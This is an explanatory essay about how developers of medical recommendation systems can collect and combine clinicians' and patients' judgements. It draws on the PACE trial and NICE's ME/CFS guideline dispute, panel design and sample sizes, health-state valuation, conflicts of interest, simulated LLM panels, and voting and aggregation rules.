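Both definitions also had requirements for fatigue, and the definition of recovery had others, such as patients' ratings of their overall health. Even so, the published threshold of 60 is hard to defend as part of recovery, because people had to score 65 or less to enter the trial. A participant could join with a score of 65, fall to 60 and still meet that part of the definition.

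In Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, three of the PACE researchers replied that they had changed the scoring of the main outcomes on statistical advice, with the approval of the trial's oversight committees and before analysing the data. They pointed out that recovery has no generally accepted definition, and that GET and CBT did better under every definition they tried. They preferred their own definition because it gave recovery rates closer to those in the literature and in their clinical experience. In Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), *Response*, the critics objected that the researchers had treated the protocol as a preliminary plan, when it should have bound them like a contract.

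The choice of threshold affects the size of the benefit less than the percentages suggest. Compared with specialist care alone, GET helped 11 more people in every 100 improve under the protocol's definition and 16 more under the published one. Wilshire and colleagues found that the 11-point difference was not statistically significant after correcting for five or six comparisons, though Sharpe and colleagues would have corrected for only two.

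A patient who asks how likely she is to improve could be told 21% or 61%. Statisticians can calculate how many people score above 60, but they can't determine whether a score of 60 counts as recovery. A former teacher who can walk to the shops but not get through a day at school may not think she has recovered. People who live with the condition have at least as good a claim as researchers to say what "recovery" should mean.

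### Which outcome to measure

The PACE researchers judged the treatments mainly by participants' own ratings of fatigue and physical function. Measures not based on self-ratings gave less encouraging results. People in the GET group walked about 10–12% further in six minutes than those who had specialist care alone, but about 30% of participants in these groups did not complete the test. Wilshire and colleagues used the published summaries and found no significant effect on fitness, days lost from work or the share of people receiving disability benefits.

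They argue that the modest gains in self-ratings could reflect how people reported their symptoms, because everyone knew which treatment they were getting. Sharpe and colleagues answer part of this well by pointing out that, before treatment, participants found pacing about as credible as GET and more credible than CBT, yet pacing did worst. If faith in a treatment explained the results, pacing should have done better. But this does not rule out a bias specific to GET and CBT. Therapists encouraged people in the CBT group to see their symptoms as the result of anxiety, deconditioning or paying too much attention to them, which may have changed both how tired they were and how they rated their fatigue.

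Whether self-ratings were biased is a factual question, but whether fatigue matters more than work depends on what the patient values. A treatment that makes people feel less exhausted without getting them back to work could satisfy one patient and disappoint another. The trial's headline result was about fatigue and physical function, so anyone who relies on it alone accepts the researchers' choice of outcomes. In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee behind the later guideline describes "considerable controversy" over outcome measures and calls for research to agree on a core set for all trials.

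### The 2021 guideline

An internal NICE review concluded in 2017 that no new evidence justified changing the 2007 guideline on ME/CFS, but NICE decided to revise it anyway. The new committee included people who had lived with the illness. In November 2020 it published a draft advising against graded exercise therapy (GET), citing harms patients had reported and the committee's experience of what happens when people exceed their energy limits.

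Three clinicians resigned from the guideline committee before the final version was published. NICE paused publication in August 2021, a day before the planned date, because professional groups objected. It met these groups and patient organisations in October and published the guideline at the end of that month.

NICE rated the evidence for the benefits of GET and CBT as low or very low in certainty. In its guideline, it tells clinicians not to offer GET, which it defines as a programme with fixed increases in activity, or any programme based on the theory that deconditioning and avoidance of exercise keep people ill. It does allow a personalised exercise programme for patients who want one, supervised by a physiotherapist with expertise in ME/CFS. According to the recommendations reproduced in the ME Association's *NICE Guideline > Incorporating physical activity and exercise*, patients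 first reduce their activity below its usual level and keep it steady, then adjust it up or down.

A large group of clinicians and researchers attacked the guideline in White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*. They listed eight faults, and four of their arguments bear directly on how values enter evidence:

- **Time point.** NICE used the last measurement from each trial. For PACE this came two and a half years after people joined, when 44% had received more of the treatments and the groups no longer differed.
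- **Diagnosis.** NICE downgraded trials that had not required participants to have post-exertional malaise. But 85% of participants in eight CBT trials reported it, and CBT worked about as well for them as for the others.
- **Subjective measures.** NICE discounted self-rated fatigue as subjective, although doctors diagnose the illness from equally subjective symptoms.
- **The replacement.** NICE recommended "energy management" based on the committee's experience. In PACE, the similar approach of pacing was no better than specialist care alone.

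In 2024, Barry, Kelley and colleagues replied in *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* that the critics had misread or misunderstood the guideline and how NICE produced it. In a passage quoted on a patient forum's page about the paper, they noted that people commenting on NICE's depression guideline had asked it to use one- and two-year results. That is a good reason to look at long-term results, but not to leave out the 12-month results, which were the last collected before many participants changed treatment. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Peter White, one of the critics, co-authored the PACE trial and Peter Barry chaired the guideline committee.

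The two sides also disagree about what GET is. White and colleagues found no trial that prescribed fixed increases. They quote PACE's instructions to patients to add a little more activity only once the current level "feels OK". *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature*, a 2025 reply to them, argues that the therapists' manual shows the increases were fixed. This dispute is about what the therapists did, so records of the therapy sessions could help settle it without anyone having to weigh values.

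### How much proof of harm is enough

The trials provide the best evidence that GET is safe. White and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ten trials, in which people given GET were no more likely than others to withdraw from treatment or to rate their overall health as worse. *A scoping review of ‘Pacing’ for management of Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* reports that in PACE, physical function worsened in 11% of people given GET, 18% of those given specialist care alone and 25% of those given pacing.

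There were also warning signs. In the meta-analysis, 11% of people given GET dropped out of follow-up, compared with 7% of the others. Wilshire and colleagues report that 8% of the GET group in PACE had a serious adverse event, such as a hospital admission, compared with 4% of those who had specialist care alone. These figures include events whether or not the treatment caused them. PACE also recruited only people with mild to moderate illness, so its results cannot show that GET is safe for housebound people.

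Patients' own reports were much worse. In 2017, Geraghty, Hann and Kurtev compared patient surveys and found that 54% to 74% of people who had tried GET reported a negative response. These figures are too high to ignore, though they probably overstate the average harm, because people with bad experiences have more reason to answer and some would have got worse without treatment. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that the survey respondents may have differed from the trial participants, or that therapists outside the trial increased activity too quickly. If so, GET could be safe in a well-run trial and still harm many patients in ordinary clinics.

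Should a panel withdraw a treatment on this evidence? In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure we need to be before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose p is the probability that offering GET does more harm than good. H is how bad it would be to offer it if it is harmful, and B is how bad it would be to withhold it if it is helpful. Withdrawing the treatment is the better choice when

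p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would withdraw GET if p is above 0.5. Someone who thinks making patients housebound is four times as bad as denying them a modest benefit would withdraw it if p is above 0.2. If both read the studies and put p at 0.3, only the second would withdraw GET from the guideline, even though they agree about the evidence.

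A patient who has relapsed after exercise may set H very high, and a doctor who has seen patients recover with GET may set B very high, but neither figure comes from a trial. White and colleagues say NICE failed to follow the usual ranking of evidence when it used patient surveys and interviews, and they are right that trials are better at isolating a treatment's effects. But the ranking does not determine how much evidence of harm is enough to act on.

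Withdrawing a treatment for everyone also affects people who would have accepted the risk. White and colleagues worry that clinicians can no longer offer GET to patients who want it. The guideline's personalised programme partly addresses this concern, and NICE expects professionals to consider each patient's needs, preferences and values when applying its guidelines.

The 2021 guideline applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and is recognised in Scotland. The ME Association and the association for professionals in UK specialist services both support it. Action for ME, the charity that helped design PACE, now opposes graded exercise therapy, and its *Risks of graded exercise therapy (GET)* (2025) states that nobody with ME should be offered it. The agreement is not international, since an undated page from RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, still describes incremental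 exercise for the condition, though with warnings about vulnerable patients.

### Sorting the questions

A developer can start by listing every question that someone had to answer to reach a recommendation. For example, "Offer GET" depends on how many people improve, what counts as improvement, whether this patient has ME/CFS and how she feels about the risk of a relapse. For each question, the developer can then apply the following tests in order, stopping at the first one that fits.

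1. **Does the question mix facts and values?** Split it and sort the parts separately. If it won't split, or if the answer would remove an option for everyone, clinicians and the community should decide it jointly. *Example: how likely must lasting harm be before the system stops suggesting GET to anyone?*
2. **Is it a factual question that good studies have answered?** Use the evidence. *Example: how many strokes does warfarin prevent per 100 people at this level of risk?*
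3. **Is it a factual question that needs medical judgement?** Ask clinicians. *Example: do this patient's kidney problems make a drug unsafe for him?*
4. **Is it about values, and can the person affected answer it?** Ask the individual. *Example: would she accept two more severe bleeds per 100 people to prevent one stroke?*
5. **Is it about values, but needs an answer before any individual arrives? Or is it about daily life with the condition?** Ask the community. *Example: which everyday abilities should a summary of ME/CFS treatments cover?*

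Some questions have parts that need separate answers. For "What counts as recovery?", the community should decide which abilities matter, and studies can show whether a questionnaire measures them reliably. The cut-off for recovery should be a joint decision, because a demanding one may leave too few recovered patients to compare treatments, while a lenient one may count people who still feel ill as recovered.

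Whoever sorts the questions can also assign them to the wrong group. The PACE researchers treated the recovery threshold as a technical matter, while many patients thought it misrepresented their lives. A developer can guard against this by having clinicians and community members sort the list separately, then treating any question they place differently as a joint one until they agree. A question's classification can also change as evidence arrives. Whether GET is safer when patients control the pace is a matter of judgement for now, but a trial comparing the two approaches could make it a question that evidence can answer.

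## Collecting judgements that can be compared

Once a developer has sorted the questions, some recommendations still need a judgement from both clinicians and the patient community. Even if the two panels share the same values, their endorsement scores can differ because they looked at different cases, knew different facts or answered different questions. To rule this out, the developer has to define each group, recruit from it, inform both groups equally, ask them the same question about the same cases, and record how much the members of each group disagree with one another.

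### Defining and recruiting the groups

"People with atrial fibrillation" includes people diagnosed last week, people who have taken anticoagulants for ten years, and people who stopped after a bleed. Their answers will probably differ, so the developer should decide whom the score should represent before recruiting anyone. The natural choice is the people the system will advise. Carers should have a separate score. The developer should also define which clinicians to include, because a panel of cardiologists leaves out the general practitioners who prescribe anticoagulants and the pharmacists who hear about missed doses.

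How a study defines patients can change its result. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate therapists' and language models' answers to the same mental health questions. Members of the public who had never had therapy preferred ChatGPT's answers to the therapists' more strongly than those with less than a year of therapy did. There was no such difference for Gemini's answers.

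No single recruitment source reaches everyone. A clinic's register includes people who never post online but misses those who have stopped seeing doctors. Charities and forums can reach some of them. A developer can invite people at random from a register, add others through charities, and record where each person came from to check whether scores differ by source. Wang and colleagues recruited members of the public through a paid survey site. They recruited therapists through email lists and personal referrals because such sites cannot reliably verify professional credentials. That is a good reason to recruit therapists separately, but people who refer one another may think alike.

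### Giving both groups the same facts

The physicians and patients in Nova Scotia worked from the same charts. If clinicians answer from memory and patients from a leaflet, nobody can tell whether a gap between their answers reflects a difference in values or in beliefs. Each case should come with a page that lists the options, the likely outcomes per 100 people and the certainty of the evidence. A short test can check that panellists have understood the page, for example by asking how many of 100 people on the drug will have a stroke.

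Trials often don't measure what patients care about. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Khan, Sauve and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 18% of randomised trials in diabetes had a patient-important outcome, such as quality of life, amputation or loss of vision, as their main measure. The page should list these outcomes and mark any that nobody has measured as unknown. Otherwise a panellist may assume that the treatment does not affect them.

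Some panellists will reject the facts presented on the form, as many people with ME/CFS would reject the published recovery rates from the PACE trial. The form should let them say so, or the developer will mistake a dispute about evidence for a difference in values.

### Asking the same question

Many studies that appear to compare clinicians with lay people ask the two groups to judge different things. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models each answer 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps to take).

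| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

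Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians distinguished between the models and the lay people hardly did, which is true of trustworthiness. But the lay people ranked the models on actionability in the same order as the physicians ranked them on accuracy, with a wider gap between first and last (0.71 points compared with 0.54). On ease of understanding, the lay people reversed that order. The physicians saw almost no difference between the models in logical consistency. The two groups can therefore seem to agree, to disagree, or to differ in how discerning they are, depending on which criteria a reader compares.

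The lay people were also not a patient community. Their average age was about 25, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree.

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026), experts rated answers for accuracy, style and precision, and patients rated them for trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone. Answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote under instructions to use simple language averaged 1.50 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.75 for trust. The expert ratings are too weak to show that patients trust dangerous advice. The paper does not give the number of experts, and the standard deviations fit a panel of only two. One entry, an average of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper also calls the expert assessment "simulated" in one place and human in another. Even if the figures were right, they would not show that patients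 and experts disagreed, because the two groups rated different qualities.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking both groups how far they agreed with the same five statements, such as "This response is clear" and "Overall, I like this answer". The therapists also judged whether each answer was professionally acceptable. Both groups tended to rate the models' answers above the therapists', although many of the therapists' results would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. These ratings are a poor substitute for asking whether people endorse chatbots, since about three-quarters of the public said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot even for general information.

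The study also cannot provide an endorsement score for any particular answer, because each participant rated answers to three of the 90 questions. On average, each question had five raters from the public and fewer than one therapist.

A developer who wants endorsement scores should ask directly, "Should the system recommend this option to this person?" and offer the answers yes, no and "I can't judge". The form should then ask anyone who says no whether they doubt that the treatment works, think it is unsafe, or think its benefit isn't worth the burden. A similar question for those who said yes would have separated the two possible meanings of an ALS patient's support for lithium.

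Even the Nova Scotia study fell slightly short of this standard. Patients said whether they would take warfarin themselves, while physicians said whether they would recommend it to someone else. People may advise others more cautiously than they choose for themselves, so part of the gap may come from the different questions. Asking both groups about the same described patient removes that difference. A separate question can cover what each panellist would choose for herself.

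The developer should hide the source of each recommendation and vary the order of the options. It also helps to include a few cases with a plainly dangerous recommendation, such as a drug the patient is allergic to. These cases test how well each panel detects errors, which the developer needs to know before relying on that panel's judgements of safety.

### Recording disagreement

A score of 0.6 could come from a panel whose members firmly disagree or from one whose members were mostly guessing. The developer can tell these apart by giving the panel a few of the same cases again a week or two later. If nearly everyone gives the same answer as before, the split reflects a real difference of opinion. If people change their answers about half the time, the question is probably unclear or the case lacks information.

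Where panellists rate quality on a scale, their reliability also depends on how many there are. Afolabi and colleagues calculated how consistently each panel's average distinguished one answer from another, on a scale where 0 means that the differences are all noise and 1 means that none of them are. The physicians scored 0.49 and the lay people 0.50. The panels look equally reliable, but the lay panel was twice the size. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability (R′) of a panel m times as large as one with reliability R:

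R′ = mR / (1 + (m − 1)R)

To reach 0.8, a common target, the study would have needed about 21 physicians or 40 lay people. This calculation treats disagreement as error, which is reasonable for a question about accuracy. In a preference-sensitive decision, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn, and a larger panel will measure it better but won't remove it. The developer should keep each person's answers, along with details such as severity and past treatment, not just the average.

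### Votes, panels, choice experiments and deliberation

Developers can collect judgements in several ways, which measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forum vote | The opinions of whoever sees the question and answers | Nobody knows whom the voters represent |
| Recruited panel | The share of a defined group that endorses each recommendation | It covers only the cases the panel sees |
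| Discrete choice experiment | How much of one outcome people will trade for another | It covers only the outcomes in the design |
| Deliberative panel | What people conclude after studying the evidence and talking to one another | It is small, and members may feel pressure to agree |

A recruited panel is the most direct source of an endorsement score. But a system will handle thousands of combinations of age, risk and other illnesses, and no panel can judge them all.

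A discrete choice experiment can help fill the gaps. Participants choose repeatedly between two options whose features vary, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature influenced their choices. If the Japanese patients' ratio of 2.6 between a disabling stroke and a major bleed holds for each event, a patient with average preferences would accept two extra bleeds, but not three, to prevent one stroke. A system could apply the same ratio to a patient whose risks no panellist had considered. The result is a prediction, so the developer should check it against a recruited panel's answers to some real cases. The average also hides variation between patients, since some would accept ten bleeds to prevent a stroke and others would accept none.

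Deliberation suits questions that need a joint answer, such as the cut-off for recovery from ME/CFS. Participants have time to question experts and learn why others disagree. Discussion can also lead patients to drop a concern, as it did in the Quebec trial, so a developer should collect private answers before and after it.

Forum votes cost the least to collect but are the least suitable for calculating a score. They are more useful at the start, when the developer needs to find out which options and harms to include.

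### How many people to ask

A panel's score is only an estimate of what the whole group would say. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of people. If 15 of 25 clinicians endorse a recommendation, their score is 0.60 and the margin is 0.19, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 79%. If 220 of 400 patients endorse it, their score is 0.55 and the margin is 0.05, which gives a range of 50% to 60%.

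A developer could not conclude from these results that clinicians like the recommendation more than patients do. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is √(0.19² + 0.05²), or about 0.20 (20 points), so the clinicians' true score could be anywhere from 25 points higher than the patients' to 15 points lower. Doubling the number of clinicians to 50 would reduce the margin to about 14 points, while doubling the number of patients to 800 would hardly change it, so extra money should usually go to the smaller panel.

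These margins cover only the chance variation in a random sample. Suppose that half of the 100,000 people with a condition endorse a treatment, and that an open online poll attracts 8% of those who do and 2% of those who don't. The poll gets 4,000 votes in favour and 1,000 against, so its result is 80% support, with a margin of about one point, when the true figure is 50%. A random sample of only 100 people would have a margin of ten points but would almost certainly come closer to the truth. Adjusting the poll for age and sex would not help much if supporters and opponents were alike in both.

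### Current patients or the general public

Health economists have long disagreed about whether to collect judgements from people who have a condition or from members of the public who might get it. The dispute centres on the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, which gives 3,125 possible health states. To compare treatments, economists give each state a value, where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative values are worse.

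The time trade-off is one way to value a health state. A participant considers living in that state for ten years and says how many years in full health would be equally good. If she says seven, the state is worth 0.7 to her. NICE uses values from the general public, most of whom have to imagine the state, while the Swedish agency that decides which drugs to subsidise has preferred values from people living in it.

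The choice between patients' and the public's values matters because people with a long-term illness often rate their lives higher than others expect. They adapt, while healthy people asked to imagine an illness tend to think about what they would lose. Suppose the public values a health state at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.7. A cure that gave someone ten years in full health instead of in that state would be worth five extra years of healthy life on the public's values, but only three on the patients'. Using patients' values could therefore make a treatment for them look less worthwhile. The gap does not always run this way. People with depression, for example, may rate it as worse than others imagine.

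Supporters of public values argue that taxpayers fund the health service, that anyone may fall ill, and that the public has no special interest in any one disease. Supporters of patients' values reply that the public is guessing about something patients know. The case for public values is strongest when a decision spends a shared budget, and much weaker when a woman is choosing between two anticoagulants that cost about the same, since she will bear nearly all the consequences. For most preference-sensitive recommendations, a developer should therefore ask patients. The public has a stronger claim on decisions about antibiotics, where resistance affects everyone, or very expensive drugs.

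Adaptation also creates a difficulty within the patient community. Someone diagnosed last week is in some ways closer to the public than to people who have had the condition for ten years. Long-term patients know what living with it is like, but they may have forgotten how it felt at first, and those who coped badly may no longer take part. A developer can collect separate scores from new and experienced patients. If the scores differ, the system can tell a new patient so, which may help her more than an average of the two.

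### Industry funding and organised voting

Drug companies often fund both the specialists who prescribe their products and the charities that represent people who take them. Khan and colleagues describe private sponsors who treat medical research as an investment, and they call for openness about funding, which panels also need. In the United States, the public Open Payments database lists what drug and device companies pay individual doctors. It does not cover patient charities, so developers have to ask them about their funding.

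Conflict-of-interest rules should be equally strict for patient-community and clinician panellists. All panellists, and the organisations that help recruit them, should declare recent payments from the makers of any option under consideration. Clinicians should also declare whether they earn more from one option than another, as a surgeon paid per operation does.

Excluding everyone with a financial interest might leave nobody to ask about a rare disease, where the few specialists run the companies' trials and the only charity depends on those companies' grants. A workable compromise is to exclude people with a large personal stake, such as shares in the company, and calculate the score with and without the others who declared payments. Suppose 15 of 25 clinicians endorse a drug, and eight of the 25 have taken money from its maker. If seven of those eight endorse it, the score among the other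 17 is 8/17, or 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the whole panel. This gap would be a good reason to recruit more clinicians without a financial interest, but it would not prove that the money influenced anyone. Clinicians who worked on the trials may know the drug better, and a gap this size could be chance in such a small panel.

Organised voting can distort a score even when no money is involved. A charity that urges its members to take part may help by reaching people who would not otherwise have responded, but it does harm when it tells them what to answer. A company or activist with dozens of false accounts does more harm. Professional societies can mobilise their members just as charities do.

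The best protection against an organised campaign is to let only invited people vote. A campaign can still influence what they think, but it can't add voters. The developer should also confirm each person's diagnosis or professional registration, accept one response from each, and keep the exact cases private until voting closes. If an open poll is unavoidable, the developer should treat a sudden rush of identical answers as a warning sign and publish the result separately from the invited panel's score. The poll's comments may still be valuable, because a campaign can draw attention to a real harm.

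### Simulated panels

Recruiting people is slow and costly, so a developer might have language models play the patients and clinicians instead. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated stakeholders keep their own priorities when they confer. Three agents, all running on the small model Qwen3.5-4B, played staff at an outpatient clinic. Their roles stressed different priorities: timely access for patients for the intake agent, a sustainable workload for the provider, and efficient use of the clinic's time for the scheduler.

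Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9. The agents did this for ten invented clinics under four conditions, such as long waits or heavy overtime. The researchers converted the ratings into shares and checked whether each agent gave its own concern a larger share than the other two agents did. With three agents and four conditions, this made 12 comparisons. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging either scores alone or scores and arguments. As a baseline, the researchers used a fixed formula to move the original scores towards the group average.

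| | Role difference present | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

After exchanging scores, the agents showed the opposite of their expected priorities more often than the expected ones, even though their role instructions had not changed. The formula preserved all 12 differences, but only because it moves every score the same proportion of the way to the average, which can't change their order.

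When the clinic faced heavy overtime, the agents' ratings were about twice as far apart after deliberation as before, but their disagreement no longer matched their roles. A developer who checked only whether the simulated panel still disagreed would have missed this. Deliberation also made the agents less responsive to the clinic's circumstances. Before deliberation, displaying a longer waiting time raised the importance they gave to waiting by 0.59 points on average. The increase was only 0.29 after they exchanged scores and 0.19 after they exchanged arguments.

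In a second experiment, agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. Their choices depended largely on which plan was presented first. Information about the plans' waiting times and opening hours improved predictions of the choice in only two of the six combinations of model and role.

Neither experiment concerned treatment. Larger models might do better. No agent played a patient in the deliberation experiment, and Boresta and colleagues did not compare the agents with real people, so even the clear role differences before deliberation show only that the model responded to its instructions. Simulated panellists could help a developer find confusing questions before paying real panellists. The developer would have to check the simulated answers against a recruited panel's answers to the same cases before using the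 simulated answers as endorsement scores.

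## Combining the judgements with weights, minimums and vetoes

When both panels have judged the same recommendations, each recommendation has two endorsement scores. If one option scores highest with both groups, choosing is easy. Otherwise the developer needs a rule, and the simplest is a weighted sum:

S = λc + (1 − λ)d

Here c is the patient community's endorsement score, d is the clinicians' score and λ is the community weight. The system recommends the option with the highest S. At λ = 0.4, one point from the clinicians counts as much as 1.5 points from the community, because 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

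An invented example has three options. A is a treatment that is popular with patients but has little research behind it. B is a three-month trial of A, with regular check-ups, which ends unless the patient improves. C is the treatment in the clinical guideline. The table shows the endorsement scores and the results of applying several rules to them.

| | A: popular treatment | B: monitored trial of A | C: guideline treatment | Recommended |
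|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community score (c) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | |
| Clinicians' score (d) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.92 | |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 | C |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 | A |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.35 | B |
| Product of the two scores | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.32 | B |
| Highest c among options with d of at least 0.5 | excluded | 0.55 | 0.35 | B |

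Under the weighted sum, C comes first until λ reaches about 0.53, and A comes first above that. So moving λ from 0.52 to 0.54 replaces a treatment that 92% of clinicians endorse with one that 30% endorse.

No value of λ ranks B first, because B beats A only when λ is below 0.46 and beats C only when λ is above 0.62. Yet neither A nor C scores higher than B with both groups, and B is the only option that most of each group endorses. A developer who tested every value of λ might therefore conclude that every option must go against one group's judgement.

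### What a weighted sum assumes

B loses at every weight because an even mix of A and C scores higher on both measures. If a clinic gave A to half of its patients and C to the other half, the average community score would be 0.625 and the average clinicians' score 0.61, both slightly higher than B's. The mix therefore has a higher weighted sum than B whatever the weight, so at least one of A and C must too. B would need a clinicians' score of about 0.70 to come first at even one value of λ.

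Whether the mixture is better than B depends on what the scores mean. If they measured how much good each treatment does, the clinic would do more good by splitting its patients between A and C. But if each patient should get a recommendation that both groups can accept, the mixture is worse, because every patient gets a recommendation that most of one group rejects.

The best-known argument for weighted sums comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each individual's preferences between risky prospects are consistent enough for a number, called utility, to represent how good each outcome is for that person. He also assumed that society's preferences are consistent in the same way, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that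 the value of an outcome to society is a weighted sum of its utilities to individuals.

The theorem does not require equal weights, as the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He thought that someone judging impartially would choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, and would therefore care about average utility.

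Harsanyi's argument gives only limited support to a weighted sum of endorsement scores, because these scores are not utilities. A treatment that 90% of patients find slightly helpful and one that 90% find life-changing can both score 0.90. The clinicians' score reflects their opinion of somebody else's treatment, so it does not measure effects on the clinicians themselves. Harsanyi gives a reason to add up benefits to the people affected, not the votes of two panels. The sum may still be a useful rule of thumb, since it is easy to explain and compute.

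A weighted sum also assumes that a difference of 0.1 means the same in both groups. It may not. One panel might endorse anything reasonable, while the other endorses only its favourites. Some developers would correct for this by rescaling each group's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

After rescaling, A scores 1 with the community and 0 with clinicians, and C scores the reverse, so the value of λ at which the recommendation switches between them moves from 0.53 to 0.50. A hospital that had chosen λ = 0.52 would recommend C using the original scores and A using the rescaled ones.

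Rescaling also makes the result depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds option D, which 40% of the community and no clinicians endorse. D can't come first, but it extends the clinicians' range down to 0. This raises A's rescaled score with clinicians from 0 to 0.33 and lowers the value of λ at which the advice switches from C to A from 0.50 to 0.40. At λ = 0.45, adding D therefore changes the system's advice from C to A.

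*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) describes a way to build several groups' priorities into tests of AI systems, with an explicit weight for each group. Before applying the weights, the method converts each group's preferences with a function the designer picks. An exponential function exaggerates large differences, while a logistic one compresses extreme values. The framework is purely theoretical, but it shows that a declared weight means little unless the developer also declares how it converted the scores.

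### When the panels only rank the options

Some panels rank options instead of endorsing them one at a time. In the example, the community would rank the options A, B, C, and clinicians would rank them C, B, A. These rankings would stay the same if B's scores fell from 0.55 and 0.60 to 0.36 and 0.31, although B would then be a poor compromise. If each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three options tie.

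Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this loss of information has no perfect remedy. His theorem concerns methods that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, the options can be anything from election candidates to ways of distributing income, so they can also be treatments. No method can meet all of these conditions:

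- it works for every possible combination of rankings;
- if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two; and
- no individual's ranking always decides the result.

If each panel counts as one individual, setting λ to 0 or 1 meets the first three conditions but breaks the fourth, because one panel always determines the result. Awarding points for each place in the ranking breaks the third condition.

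Arrow's theorem does not rule out a satisfactory method based on endorsement scores, because these scores contain information that rankings leave out. A's score of 0.90 can stay the same when option D joins the list, but only if panellists judge each option separately. Someone who would endorse C if it were the only treatment might reject it after seeing A on the same page. Showing panellists one recommendation at a time reduces this problem.

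### Rules that look for common ground

Comparing options by the lower of their two scores has a precedent in bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) use this term in *Bridging Systems* for systems that increase understanding and trust between divided groups. A social media feed built this way would promote posts that people on both sides like, instead of posts that attract the most clicks.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of bridging with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Participants wrote statements and voted on some of one another's, and software estimated the votes they had not cast. The organisers then scored each statement by the share who agreed with it in the group that agreed least. A language model condensed the highest-scoring statements, human experts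 reviewed the results and participants took a final vote. Every final statement had the support of at least 84% of participants on each side.

That much agreement is impressive during a war. But the participants were all peacebuilders, and the organisers had little opportunity to compare their method with others, so the scoring rule may have contributed little to the agreement.

The lowest score becomes less useful as the number of groups grows. A developer might divide the community by severity, time since diagnosis and whether someone is a patient or a carer. One small subgroup could then sink a recommendation that almost everyone else endorses, perhaps only by chance. Konya and colleagues faced this problem with age, gender and religiosity, so they also selected statements using a model from Community Notes, the feature on the social media platform X that adds context to posts. The model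 predicts person p's vote on statement s as

μ + i_p + i_s + f_p · f_s

where μ is the general tendency to agree, i_p is how readily this person agrees with anything, and f_p · f_s is how well the statement fits the person's side of the main disagreement. What remains, i_s, is the statement's appeal regardless of side. The model finds the sides from the votes without anyone labelling them. In a panel on ME/CFS, the main division might be between people who trust the PACE trial and people who don't, with some patients and clinicians on each side.

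Multiplying the two scores also favours options that both groups accept. Economists call the product of people's utilities Nash welfare. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but the first answer has the higher product, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

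The developer can include the community weight λ in the product by using c^λ × d^(1 − λ). C then comes first when λ is below 0.49, B between 0.49 and 0.58, and A above that. This gives the same ranking as a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms, so converting the scores to logarithms is enough to let B come first at some weights. The unweighted product puts B only slightly ahead of C. If one more patient in every 100 endorsed C, its product would rise from 0.322 to 0.331, just above B's 0.330.

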